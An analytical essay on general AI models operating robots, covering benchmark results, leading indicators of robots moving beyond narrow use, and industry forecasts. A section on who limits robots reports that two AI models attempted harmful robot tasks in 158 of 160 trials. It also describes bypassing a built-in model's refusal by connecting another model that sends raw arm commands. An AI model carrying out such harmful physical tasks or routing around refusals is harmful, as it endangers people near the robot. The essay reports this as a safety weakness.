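In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of connecting general models to robots, testing 12 models from five providers. They work with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In one test, the model saw camera images of a simulated kitchen and chose each movement of a robot arm. It had five attempts at each of 40 tasks, such as putting a plate on the stove. Claude Mythos Preview did best, succeeding in 5.5 per cent of attempts, and several models never succeeded. Understanding Robots gives MolmoAct, a VLA trained for this kind of work, a score of 86 per cent.

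The researchers then had MolmoAct propose each movement and the general model accept, change or replace it. All the general models did much better this way than alone, but none of the combinations did as well as MolmoAct by itself. Mythos Preview, for example, overrode MolmoAct too often.

On three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do at all, some general models improved the results, and Mythos Preview solved a significant share. Each model had only 36 attempts at these tasks, so the figures are rough. They fit the idea that a general model helps most with unfamiliar goals and can worsen results on tasks the robot model can already do.

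Small changes to how the model was connected to the robot also made a large difference. When the researchers gave Mythos Preview a cursor it could place on the gripper camera's image to identify an object and read its distance, its success rate on ten tasks rose from 6 to 32 per cent. A test without such a tool could seriously underestimate what the model can do with a robot.

Later models needed less help. Robocurve, which tests robot models independently, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 put a block into a bowl in 5 per cent of attempts, while Astra did so in 95 per cent. General models were still slow. When a sheet of paper covered the bowl, Claude Opus 5 took seven minutes, while a specialised robot model took seven seconds.

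Astra also briefly led RoboDojo, the benchmark on which most robot models do very badly. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that Astra did very well at tasks such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. Specialised models showed the opposite pattern. Another model might have come first if the benchmark had included a few more tasks like inserting tubes into a rack, so the ranking is better evidence of Astra's planning than of its dexterity.

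### Programming a robot dog

In August 2025, Anthropic tested general models as programmers. It randomly divided eight of its researchers, none of them roboticists, into two teams and asked both to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude took about half as long as the other team.

*Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes a second phase in which Claude Opus 4.7 programmed a robot dog alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the dog, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands.

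| | Time for the four tasks that both teams had completed |
|---|---|
| People without Claude | 361 minutes |
| People with Claude Opus 4.1 | 181 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 9 minutes 35 seconds |

Each condition had only one human team, so the exact ratios mean little, but a team is extremely unlikely to take 19 times as long by chance. The tasks were mostly software work, such as connecting to the robot dog's camera. Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball, because it could move the dog behind the ball but couldn't control the push well enough to bring the ball back. A researcher with more robotics experience wrote a program that worked, so the dog's hardware was capable of the task.

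Other projects use general models to train a robot model rather than to operate the robot. WIRED's *I Gave My OpenClaw Agent a Physical Body* describes how an AI agent set up a robot arm and trained another model to pick up particular objects. ENPIRE, a research system from June 2026, goes further by letting coding agents reset the task, test the robot, study its failures and revise the training. *AI coding agents taught robots how to install GPUs and cut zip-ties* (2026) reports that the agents ran these experiments on real robots and kept the changes that raised the success rate.

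If agents can take over resetting and testing, teaching robots could become much cheaper even if no LLM ever controls a robot in a factory. The finished skill would run on a small, fast model. The owner would still have to pay for robot time and for the safety assessment.

### Failures of planning and failures of grip

Andon Labs' Butter-Bench tests how well a general model controls a small wheeled robot on a task built around passing the butter. The task involves navigation, visual understanding, planning and dealing with people, but leaves out most of the difficulty of handling objects. DigiTimes reports that Andon Labs tested six models. According to AllMind's *AI Robotics*, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 per cent and Claude Opus 4.1 37 per cent, ahead of Gemini ER 1.5, which Google built for robots. Some robots fell down stairs. These results show that the planning half of the work was far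 from solved for models from 2025.

By November 2026, moving around was the easier part, at least in simulation. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a test by Artificial Analysis in which nine general models wrote code to direct a simulated Unitree G1, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model had five practice runs at each of ten tasks before being tested in new scenes. All nine got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages.

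None of the general-purpose models put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed five dishes in the rack. Every time a robot got a box onto a shelf, it squeezed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, with 71 points out of 100 including partial credit, while the original GPT-6 Astra scored 46.1. General models are therefore improving quickly at controlling robots, but they still do poorly at tasks that need a secure grip.

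Another benchmark, Robots' Last Exam, tests whole jobs in simulated cafés, shops, warehouses and laboratories. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed 5 of 16 jobs when it controlled freely floating grippers. With a simulated two-armed robot that had realistic joints, neither Fable nor the other eight models completed any. Poor planning alone therefore doesn't explain why Fable failed every job with the robot.

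Fable also completed 46 of 80 shorter tasks from prepared starting positions, or 57.5 per cent. At that rate, a robot would finish a job of five such tasks only about 6 per cent of the time, even with a perfect plan. A better planner can retry a failed step or choose an easier way to do it, but it can't make up for a robot that usually fails at the physical movements.

Speed depends partly on ordinary software. Robocurve had Astra stand three bottles upright with real robot arms, then repeated the test with controls that let Astra send several commands at once and adjust their speed. Successes rose from 5 in 10 attempts to 10 in 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. The AI cost per attempt fell from $164.34 to $12.72, which is still more than $4 a bottle.

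Taking four minutes is acceptable when a robot is handling bottles, but balancing requires much faster control. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The general models they tested managed 0.2 to 0.4, so a fast onboard controller would still have to do the balancing. Better planning also doesn't remove the limits on touch and wear. In a later Robocurve test, 25 of 300 trials ended because an arm overheated.

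### Remembering a job that takes hours

People disagree most about long jobs, such as rebuilding an engine. Theophile Gervet of Genesis AI told Understanding AI that companies like his should build skills that last five to ten minutes, and he expects general AI companies to work out how to plan longer jobs. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the Californian robotics laboratory Pantograph, similarly told The Economist that once robots can reliably perform dexterous actions, existing AI will be able to chain them together. He also thinks that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself.

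Understanding AI doubts that the work divides neatly between a planner and a robot model, because people often learn something during one step that changes the rest of the plan. A carpenter who feels a screw bind while fitting a cabinet door may realise that the whole frame is crooked. If the robot model reports only that it has driven the screw, the planner will carry on with the next door. The robot model could send more detail, but its developer would have to know in advance which details matter, and many robots couldn't feel the screw bind at all.

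Robot models also remember little. As of September, Physical Intelligence's most recent model can remember up to 15 minutes of observations by compressing them into text. That is long enough to wash a load of dishes but not to work on an engine. A general model could keep a written log for much longer, but, as with the screw report, any detail the robot didn't write down would be lost.

Models can have a long record of a task without using it well. Berman and colleagues deleted most of the earlier steps from the models' records during arm tasks, keeping only the first ten and the latest six or twelve. Only one model's results became significantly worse, which suggests that most were relying on recent events. The models also did poorly at tasks that depended on remembering where the robot had been. With a real robot dog, every model failed to complete one loop of an office corridor. Some missed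 a turn, and others turned too far and went back the way they had come.

Gervet's division of labour seems most likely to work for jobs such as tidying a room, where a camera can confirm that each step has succeeded. It seems less likely to work for repairs and assembly, where much of the information comes from touch. Pete Florence, chief executive of Generalist, suggests a third possibility, that robot models will themselves become more general. In August both Generalist and Skild showed models that could do a task after a single human demonstration.

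### Who decides what the robot may do

Until recently, putting AI on a robot took a deliberate engineering effort. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), MIT professor Phillip Isola argues that general models could change this, because they could use any robot with an internet connection as a tool. He says the robot wouldn't need new motors, sensors or chips, and its software would only have to pass sensor data to the model and accept commands in return. But he also says that LLM-controlled robots still perform far worse than dedicated systems and that the connection could be open to hackers.

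A car has already served as such a tool. The Israeli news site Srugim describes an experiment in which Astra used an add-on driver-assistance device to steer a 2022 Toyota Corolla through a course of cones in a car park. On its second attempt, it covered 134.7 metres in 5 minutes and 22 seconds, with a person ready to brake. The car moved more slowly than most people walk, but it gained this ability without Toyota's involvement.

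If a general model can operate any robot that has a programming interface, the robot's maker no longer has sole control over which tasks it can do, but still decides whether to offer an interface and which commands the interface accepts. Astra would not extend what Timothy B. Lee's locked robot dog can do. Boston Dynamics sells joint-by-joint control of Spot only under a special licence, so a general model using the standard interface is limited to the movements the company provides.

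The level at which a maker sets a limit therefore matters more. Suppose a household robot refuses to cook because its built-in model rejects the request. The owner could connect a different model that sends arm commands directly, and nothing in those commands would identify the task as cooking. A cap on speed or force in the robot's controller would apply whichever model sent the commands.

The general model's developer could also limit the robot by training the model to refuse dangerous jobs, but so far this is weak protection. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 made an attempt in 158 of 160 trials across four harmful tasks that Robocurve thinks a safe robot should refuse. The developer could also cut off a customer's access, but the customer might then switch to another company's model without changing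 the robot.

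## Which measurements would show robots leaving narrow use

A general model that can operate any robot with a programming interface could let existing robots do more kinds of work, even if no new robots were built. Detecting this shift early requires leading indicators, which are measurements that change before robots are in wide general use. The two sides in the debate over why robots are narrow must also expect different values for an indicator, or it can't help anyone choose between their views.

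Bayes' rule shows how much a measurement is worth. Let *E* be the claim that the confinement will largely have ended by 2030, *N* the claim that it won't have, and *X* a new measurement. Then

$$\frac{P(E\mid X)}{P(N\mid X)}=\frac{P(E)}{P(N)}\times\frac{P(X\mid E)}{P(X\mid N)}.$$

Suppose someone thinks *E* and *N* are equally likely, and shipments of humanoids then double. If doubling was 95 per cent likely under *E* and 90 per cent likely under *N*, the probability of *E* rises from 50 to 51 per cent. Suppose instead that the typical working robot starts doing three jobs a month, which was 40 per cent likely under *E* and 5 per cent likely under *N*. The probability of *E* rises from 50 to 89 per cent. If the typical robot still does one job, the probability of *E* falls from 50 to about 39 per cent. These likelihoods are invented, but they show why one clear sign of breadth should shift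 the estimate more than another year of narrow robots.

The date in *E* is necessary because people who say accidental limits keep robots narrow don't say when those limits will end. Without a deadline, their view is consistent with any measurement.

### Nine indicators

| Indicator | Definition | Latest reading | Threshold | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-task success in unseen homes | Share of whole jobs finished without help in homes absent from the training data | 56% for Figure, on three jobs | 90% on ten jobs that an outsider picks | Easy jobs, tidy homes |
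| Success on unseen tasks | Share of attempts completed at tasks that the tester reveals on the day | Under 2% on RoboDojo; 60 to 80% in Physical Intelligence's own tests | 50% in an independent test | Similar tasks in the training data |
| Working hours between interventions | Operating time divided by the number of times a person helped | Minutes for open models; over 24 hours on napkins | 8 hours, on a job learned in the past month | Slow work, failures nobody noticed |
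| Robots per remote supervisor | Robots at work divided by supervisors on duty | One to five at Ambi, on site | 20 | Low wages, robots left waiting |
| Data and labour per new task | Hours of recordings, and all staff time until the robot works alone | 1 to 10 hours of data; labour rarely published | 90 minutes of labour for a robot's tenth task | Resets, tests and safety work left out |
| Distinct tasks per deployed robot per month | Effective number of tasks, weighted by working time | Unpublished, probably one or two | A median of 3 | One job split into many |
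| Share working among people without barriers | Robots in paid work within reach of people, with no fence or empty zone | Unpublished | Half of new workplace installations | Stage shows, sites that ignore the rules |
| Tasks installed by customers | Share of new tasks that owners add without the vendor's staff | Unpublished | Half | Contractors counted as customers |
| Share able to run without the vendor's servers | Robots that still do their usual work after two months offline | Unpublished; both kinds exist | Half | Locks that keep working offline |

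The thresholds are judgements, not known tipping points. The one for homes comes from Rivière and Denain, who expect that a robot that folds laundry and cleans with more than 90 per cent reliability would open a large consumer market, even at about $20,000. An outsider should pick the test jobs, because a home that a developer considers new can still contain a lot that is familiar to the robot. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, no job in Figure's test made up more than 1.9 per cent of Index, the company's collection of human video. But volunteers add nearly six years of video a day, and 1.9 per cent of one day's video would be more than 900 hours.

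A few robots have already worked more than eight hours between interventions on a single job. Infobae mentions a logistics run in which Figure's earlier model, Helix 02, worked autonomously for 200 hours. These runs fit sceptics' expectation that robots will become dependable at jobs somebody has prepared for months. The threshold requires a full shift on a job the robot learned three weeks ago because sceptics wouldn't expect a robot to manage that.

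Self-driving cars are the precedent for counting interventions. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*, calls the human intervention rate the key metric for their success. Fast Company's *Elon Musk fails to deliver on his Cybercab and Optimus promises* (2026) reports 71 miles between critical disengagements, when a person has to take control, for Tesla's system and 17,311 for Waymo's. Videos of the two cars driving smoothly through a city would not show this gap of more than 200 times. The two figures may not count quite the same events, but different definitions alone are unlikely to explain so large a difference.

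The threshold for robots per supervisor comes from the price of a home robot. If a supervisor costs $30 an hour and each robot works 100 hours a month, supervision costs $600 a month per robot with five robots per supervisor, more than the $499 that 1X plans to charge for NEO. With 20 robots per supervisor, it costs $150. Lower wages would reduce the threshold, however. The Economist notes in the article carried by Hindustan Times that some companies already use workers in low-wage countries to oversee small fleets of delivery robots. At $6 an hour, supervision would cost only $120 a month per robot with five robots per supervisor. Robots could then take on many jobs while still needing constant help, so a low number of robots per supervisor is weak evidence that they will stay narrow.

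At the prices assumed earlier for reassigning robots, a technician could spend roughly 90 minutes on a new task before the labour cost more than the robot saves in one shift. Data needs are falling. In Figure's *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, eight hours of carefully chosen demonstrations were enough to teach package handling. 凤凰网 reports that Helix 2.5, with half the adaptation data, matched in unfamiliar homes the success rate that Helix 02 had reached at a single familiar site. Developers would need four such halvings to get from eight hours to half an hour, which would leave an hour for testing, and one halving is too few to estimate how often they happen.

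Counting tasks is harder than it looks, because a vendor can call folding red towels and folding blue towels two tasks. A job should count as distinct only if it has a different goal and different kinds of object. Even then, a robot that folds towels all month and waters a plant once has hardly become a generalist. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count species in a forest where one tree dominates, and their solution works here. If a robot spends a share *p* of its working time on each task, the effective number of tasks is

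$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}.$$

A robot that spends 95 per cent of its time on towels and divides the rest equally among ten other jobs has an effective number of 1.1. One that spends half its time on a main job and divides the rest equally among four others has 3.2. A median of 3 therefore means the typical robot no longer spends most of its day on its main job.

The last three thresholds are set at half because of what changes above that point. Once most new workplace installations have no barriers, a robot's safety depends mainly on the robot rather than the room. Once owners install most new tasks, the vendor's catalogue no longer describes what its robots do. The share of robots that can work offline measures control more than breadth. If more than half can, a vendor that found a dangerous fault could no longer stop most of its robots by switching off its servers. The offline test lasts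 two months because some software, such as Intrinsic's, needs to contact the vendor only once a month.

Laboratory measures such as success on unseen tasks should change first, followed by labour per task and interventions, and then by the number of jobs that working robots do. The early measures give more warning if the robots still have to be built. Denain and Rivière point out in *How fast could robot production scale up* that factories would need time to catch up even if robots' abilities suddenly improved a great deal. But vendors can send better software to robots that customers already own, so the warning for those robots might be only weeks.

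### Why the popular signs are weak

Demonstrations, such as Figure's with the dishwasher, show that a robot can do a task, but not how often it succeeds. They show even less when people control the robots remotely. An Understanding AI article concludes that people were apparently doing so when Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a party in October 2024. Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, says in the same article that people, himself included, "are not very good at judging progress in robotics".

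Shipment figures include every robot, whatever its owner uses it for. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports Elon Musk's statement that Tesla will build 10,000 to 20,000 robots to practise tasks in what it calls an Optimus Academy. Makers worldwide shipped about 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, so Tesla could nearly double a half-year's total without any of the added robots doing a paid job. The practice might still matter later if the next model learned more from it.

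Robots' athletic records are improving much faster than their useful work. The best humanoid time for 100 metres fell from more than 20 seconds to 8.86 seconds in one year. But sceptics expected robots to run well and handle objects badly, so a faster sprint isn't evidence against their view.

Fixed benchmarks become less useful with age, though they look more scientific. According to NVIDIA, developers often train and test a model in scenes from the same visual source, so a high score may only show that the model has memorised the setting. A benchmark also can't rank models once they all score above 90 per cent. NVIDIA's own simulator helps with both problems because testers can create a new task in minutes and retire old ones.

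Small tests can also miss a robot's weak spots. In *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026) varied only an object's position, the table's height and the camera's viewpoint, yet ran more than 700 real trials for each of three tasks. The 10 to 20 trials usual in robot research would cover less than 3 per cent of those. They also fitted a statistical model to earlier results and used it to pick the most informative next trial. With a limit of 100 trials, this typically saved 20 to 40 compared with choosing at random. Even with that saving, a buyer who also cares about lighting, clutter and the wording of instructions faces far more combinations than anyone can try.

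Teams also have an incentive to cheat on popular benchmarks. RoboArena ranks models by having volunteers compare two at a time on real robots. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams signed up to judge models but often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. If they dropped the ones their own model was losing, its rank would rise. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* favours such tournaments because they need fewer costly trials and are harder to overfit than a fixed test. However, a tournament doesn't measure absolute reliability, so the top model might still fail often, only less often than the others.

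Pessimistic headlines call for the same caution. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) takes its failure rate from Stanford's AI Index, while the humanoid made by Figure failed 44 per cent of its household attempts. Both numbers can be right, because an average over household tasks depends almost entirely on which tasks the tester includes.

### Reading the indicators for one deployment

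The humanoids at BMW's Spartanburg plant are the best-documented case, so they are a fair test of the indicators. Figure 02 loaded sheet metal there for about 1,250 operating hours in 2025.

| Indicator | At Spartanburg | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct tasks per robot | 1 | Far below |
| Barriers | BMW added barriers and partitions | Below |
| Tasks installed by the customer | None reported | Probably below |
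| Hours between interventions | Figure published a target but no result | Unknown |
| Labour for the task | Unpublished, though faster than BMW expected | Unknown |
| Robots per supervisor | Unpublished | Unknown |
| Work without the vendor's servers | Unpublished; BMW wanted better 5G coverage | Unknown |

Four of the seven readings are missing, but a verdict is still possible if no plausible value would change it. If nobody had intervened in 1,250 hours, the average time between interventions would be at least about 417 hours by the rule of three, far above the eight-hour threshold. If someone had intervened once in every ten-hour shift, there would have been 125 interventions, and the average would still be above eight hours. In either case the robots would load sheet metal dependably, but their effective task number would be 1.

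The evidence supports high confidence that the Spartanburg robots were in narrow use, and nothing in the published record suggests that the deployment was about to broaden. The missing measurements could change the explanation for the narrow use, but not the conclusion that it was narrow. If interventions were very rare and teaching took a few days, the barriers and the lack of a second job would be the main reasons the robots stayed at one station. If people had to help every half-hour, the robots would not have been ready for a second job anyway.

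Good results on interventions and supervision are largely the same evidence, because a robot that rarely needs help also needs less of a supervisor's time. Treating them as independent in Bayes' rule would lead to overconfidence. Tasks, barriers and customer installation overlap less, because a different party usually decides each of them.

In its Leipzig pilot, BMW plans to try the wheeled humanoid AEON in both battery assembly and exterior parts. If one robot divided its time equally between the two jobs, its effective number would be 2. With a 70:30 split, it would be 1.7. Both are below the threshold, but either would be a real change from Spartanburg. If BMW gives each job its own robot, each robot will still be narrow.

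### Tesla's targets

Forecasts can also test the two views, if somebody checks them afterwards. Tesla has the longest public record of forecasts. The table combines reports from Fast Company, Lambert, IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk Says Optimus Robots Will Ship to Customers in 2027* (2026), Vogt's *Tesla-Aktie* (2026), and ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026).

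| Target | What happened |
|---|---|
| Build 10,000 robots in 2025 | By January 2026 Tesla had several hundred in use, mainly for learning |
| Have Optimus working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2025 | Musk claimed "simple tasks"; Fast Company found no meaningful work |
| Present the third version by March 2026 | Musk postponed it on the last day of the quarter |
| Begin limited sales to businesses by late 2026 | In October 2026 Musk moved outside deliveries to around the end of 2027 |
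| Build 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027 | Open; early production has begun in Fremont, California |

Fast Company's supply-chain sources put the number of robots built at close to 1,000, about a tenth of the target for 2025. Musk has spoken of making up to a million in 2027. Even if output rose steadily from zero to 20,000 a week over that year, the total would be about 520,000. Musk told investors that reaching full speed would take at least a year because parts of the design were still changing.

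He attributed the latest delay to the AI, the hands and durability, including the need for a robot that doesn't wear out after a month. These reasons are more informative than the dates because sceptics raise the same problems and he has an incentive to play them down. He has also promised a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody programmed in advance, but it would be just another demonstration unless Tesla also published the number of attempts.

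Betting markets did better on the near term. In spring 2026, the prediction market Polymarket put the chance of a consumer version of Optimus being released by the end of the year at 15 per cent, according to IBTimes UK's *Tesla Growth Warning* (2026). Tesla's new schedule makes it very likely that the bets against release were right. But whether a company meets its delivery dates doesn't show how quickly its robot learns or how many jobs it can do.

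### Two years, or decades

Alex Gajewski makes the boldest prediction with a deadline, that in less than two years, or by about the end of 2028, a robot will be able to assemble other robots of its kind. This prediction assumes that robots will first perform dexterous acts reliably.

Reliability is the main difficulty in having a robot build a copy of itself. IBTimes Australia reports that Optimus has about 10,000 unique parts. If a robot fitted each one correctly 99.99 per cent of the time and couldn't undo its mistakes, it would complete a copy about 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it would almost never complete one. A simpler robot would have fewer parts, and a robot that noticed errors could correct them, so the claim that robots could do this reliably isn't absurd. But Epoch's February 2026 survey put furniture assembly in its earliest stage of research.

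Gajewski's claim also needs a stricter definition before anyone can score it. Clicking ready-made arms onto a body would be much easier than threading cables through joints. A factory could also divide the assembly among 50 robots that each fit one part all day. Together they would build more robots of their own kind, but each would have an effective task number of 1. Self-assembly could therefore make robots cheap and plentiful without widening the range of tasks any one of them does.

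Understanding AI estimates that the remaining problems will take "many years — maybe even decades" but gives no date, so no event in the next few years could show the estimate to be wrong. Brooks's published predictions are easier to test because they run to 1 January 2036, and he has promised to keep reviewing his chosen technologies every January.

Sceptics have also made wrong forecasts, as Benjie Holson admitted to Scientific American after robots did most of the tasks on his first list within four months. His forecast was about laboratory results, whereas Tesla's were about products. These are only a few forecasts, but they fit the wider evidence that robots learn to do a task once long before anyone can sell them to do it every day.

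Another disagreement is about when to start counting. In Asterisk's discussion, one participant expects 10 to 20 years between a humanoid prototype with all the qualities of a human worker and 100 million or more cheap robots. Ajeya Cotra replied that companies are already making thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids, though these aren't very useful yet. If factories can expand before the robots are good, some of the growth expected to take those 10 to 20 years may happen before the prototype arrives.

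Forecasters also differ on where robots will spread first. The Economist expects low-value, low-intensity work, perhaps around the home, while Tesla plans to begin with industrial jobs that are dangerous, repetitive or run around the clock. The Economist's route would probably lead to robots doing a wider range of tasks sooner, because no single household chore would occupy a robot all day.

### What forecasting sites predict

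The Metaculus question *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot capable of learning* concerns a robot that learns new tasks from video and costs less than $20,000. In July 2026, 112 forecasters gave it a 74 per cent chance, up from 45 per cent in October 2025. The rise makes sense because prices fell over that period and several companies showed robots learning from video. The forecast is much more informative about price and teaching than about reliability.

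Forecasts for a reliable, general household robot are less optimistic. In October 2025, the median date on Metaculus was August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038, based on forecasts from only 53 people. If that range covers the middle half of the forecast, as Metaculus's ranges usually do, it implies a chance of about 30 per cent before 2030. On a similar question on the forecasting site Manifold, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed*, traders' estimate fell from 67 per cent in January 2025 to 49 per cent in December. Small differences in wording could explain some of the gap between the sites.

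In October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus' *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) estimated that 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks would be sold before 2031. Metaculus forecasts also gave Tesla an 18 per cent chance of mass production by the end of 2027 and a median date of May 2029 for sales to US consumers.

None of these questions covers how many jobs a working robot does. One question that would test the dispute directly is whether audited records will show, by the end of 2028, that at least 1,000 paid robots had a median effective task number above 3 in some month. Sceptics should give this a low probability even if they expect millions of robots to be sold. No expert panel appears to have published a comparable forecast.

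### Numbers nobody publishes

Vendors could already calculate most of the missing indicators. 1X and Figure could count the tasks each robot does if owners agreed to share the records. They could then publish a median without revealing what any one family asks for. Physical Intelligence fine-tunes and runs models for customers of its Pi API, so it could report how many tasks those customers add without its staff's help. Ultra and Weave employ the people who step in when robots fail, and they know how many robots each person watches.

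Vendors have little reason to publish poor results, though, and a company whose robots average 1.1 tasks will prefer to release a demonstration video. Stock-market listings might help, because Agility and Unitree now have public shareholders who could ask them to report hours worked and human interventions alongside revenue. Buyers have even more leverage. BMW could publish the number of interventions in its next pilot, or make publication a condition of the contract.

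Companies that install industrial robots usually record in a risk assessment whether people can enter the robot's space, but nobody adds these records together to count the robots working without barriers. The International Federation of Robotics already counts industrial robots worldwide, according to Market Business News, and could ask its sources for this number too. A count of the hours robots spend within reach of people would be more useful, because it would allow the first real injury rate for humanoids. Insurers may be the only organisations with both a reason to collect those hours and a record of the claims.

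To measure labour per task, someone would have to teach one robot ten different jobs in a row and log every hour of recording, resetting, testing and safety work, including hours spent on projects that failed. A university with one of the open models could do this in a year.

The share of robots that can run without their vendors is the easiest measurement to make, since it doesn't require the vendors' cooperation. A consumer organisation could buy one of each model, give it a week of ordinary work, disconnect it from the internet for two months and list which models still did the job.
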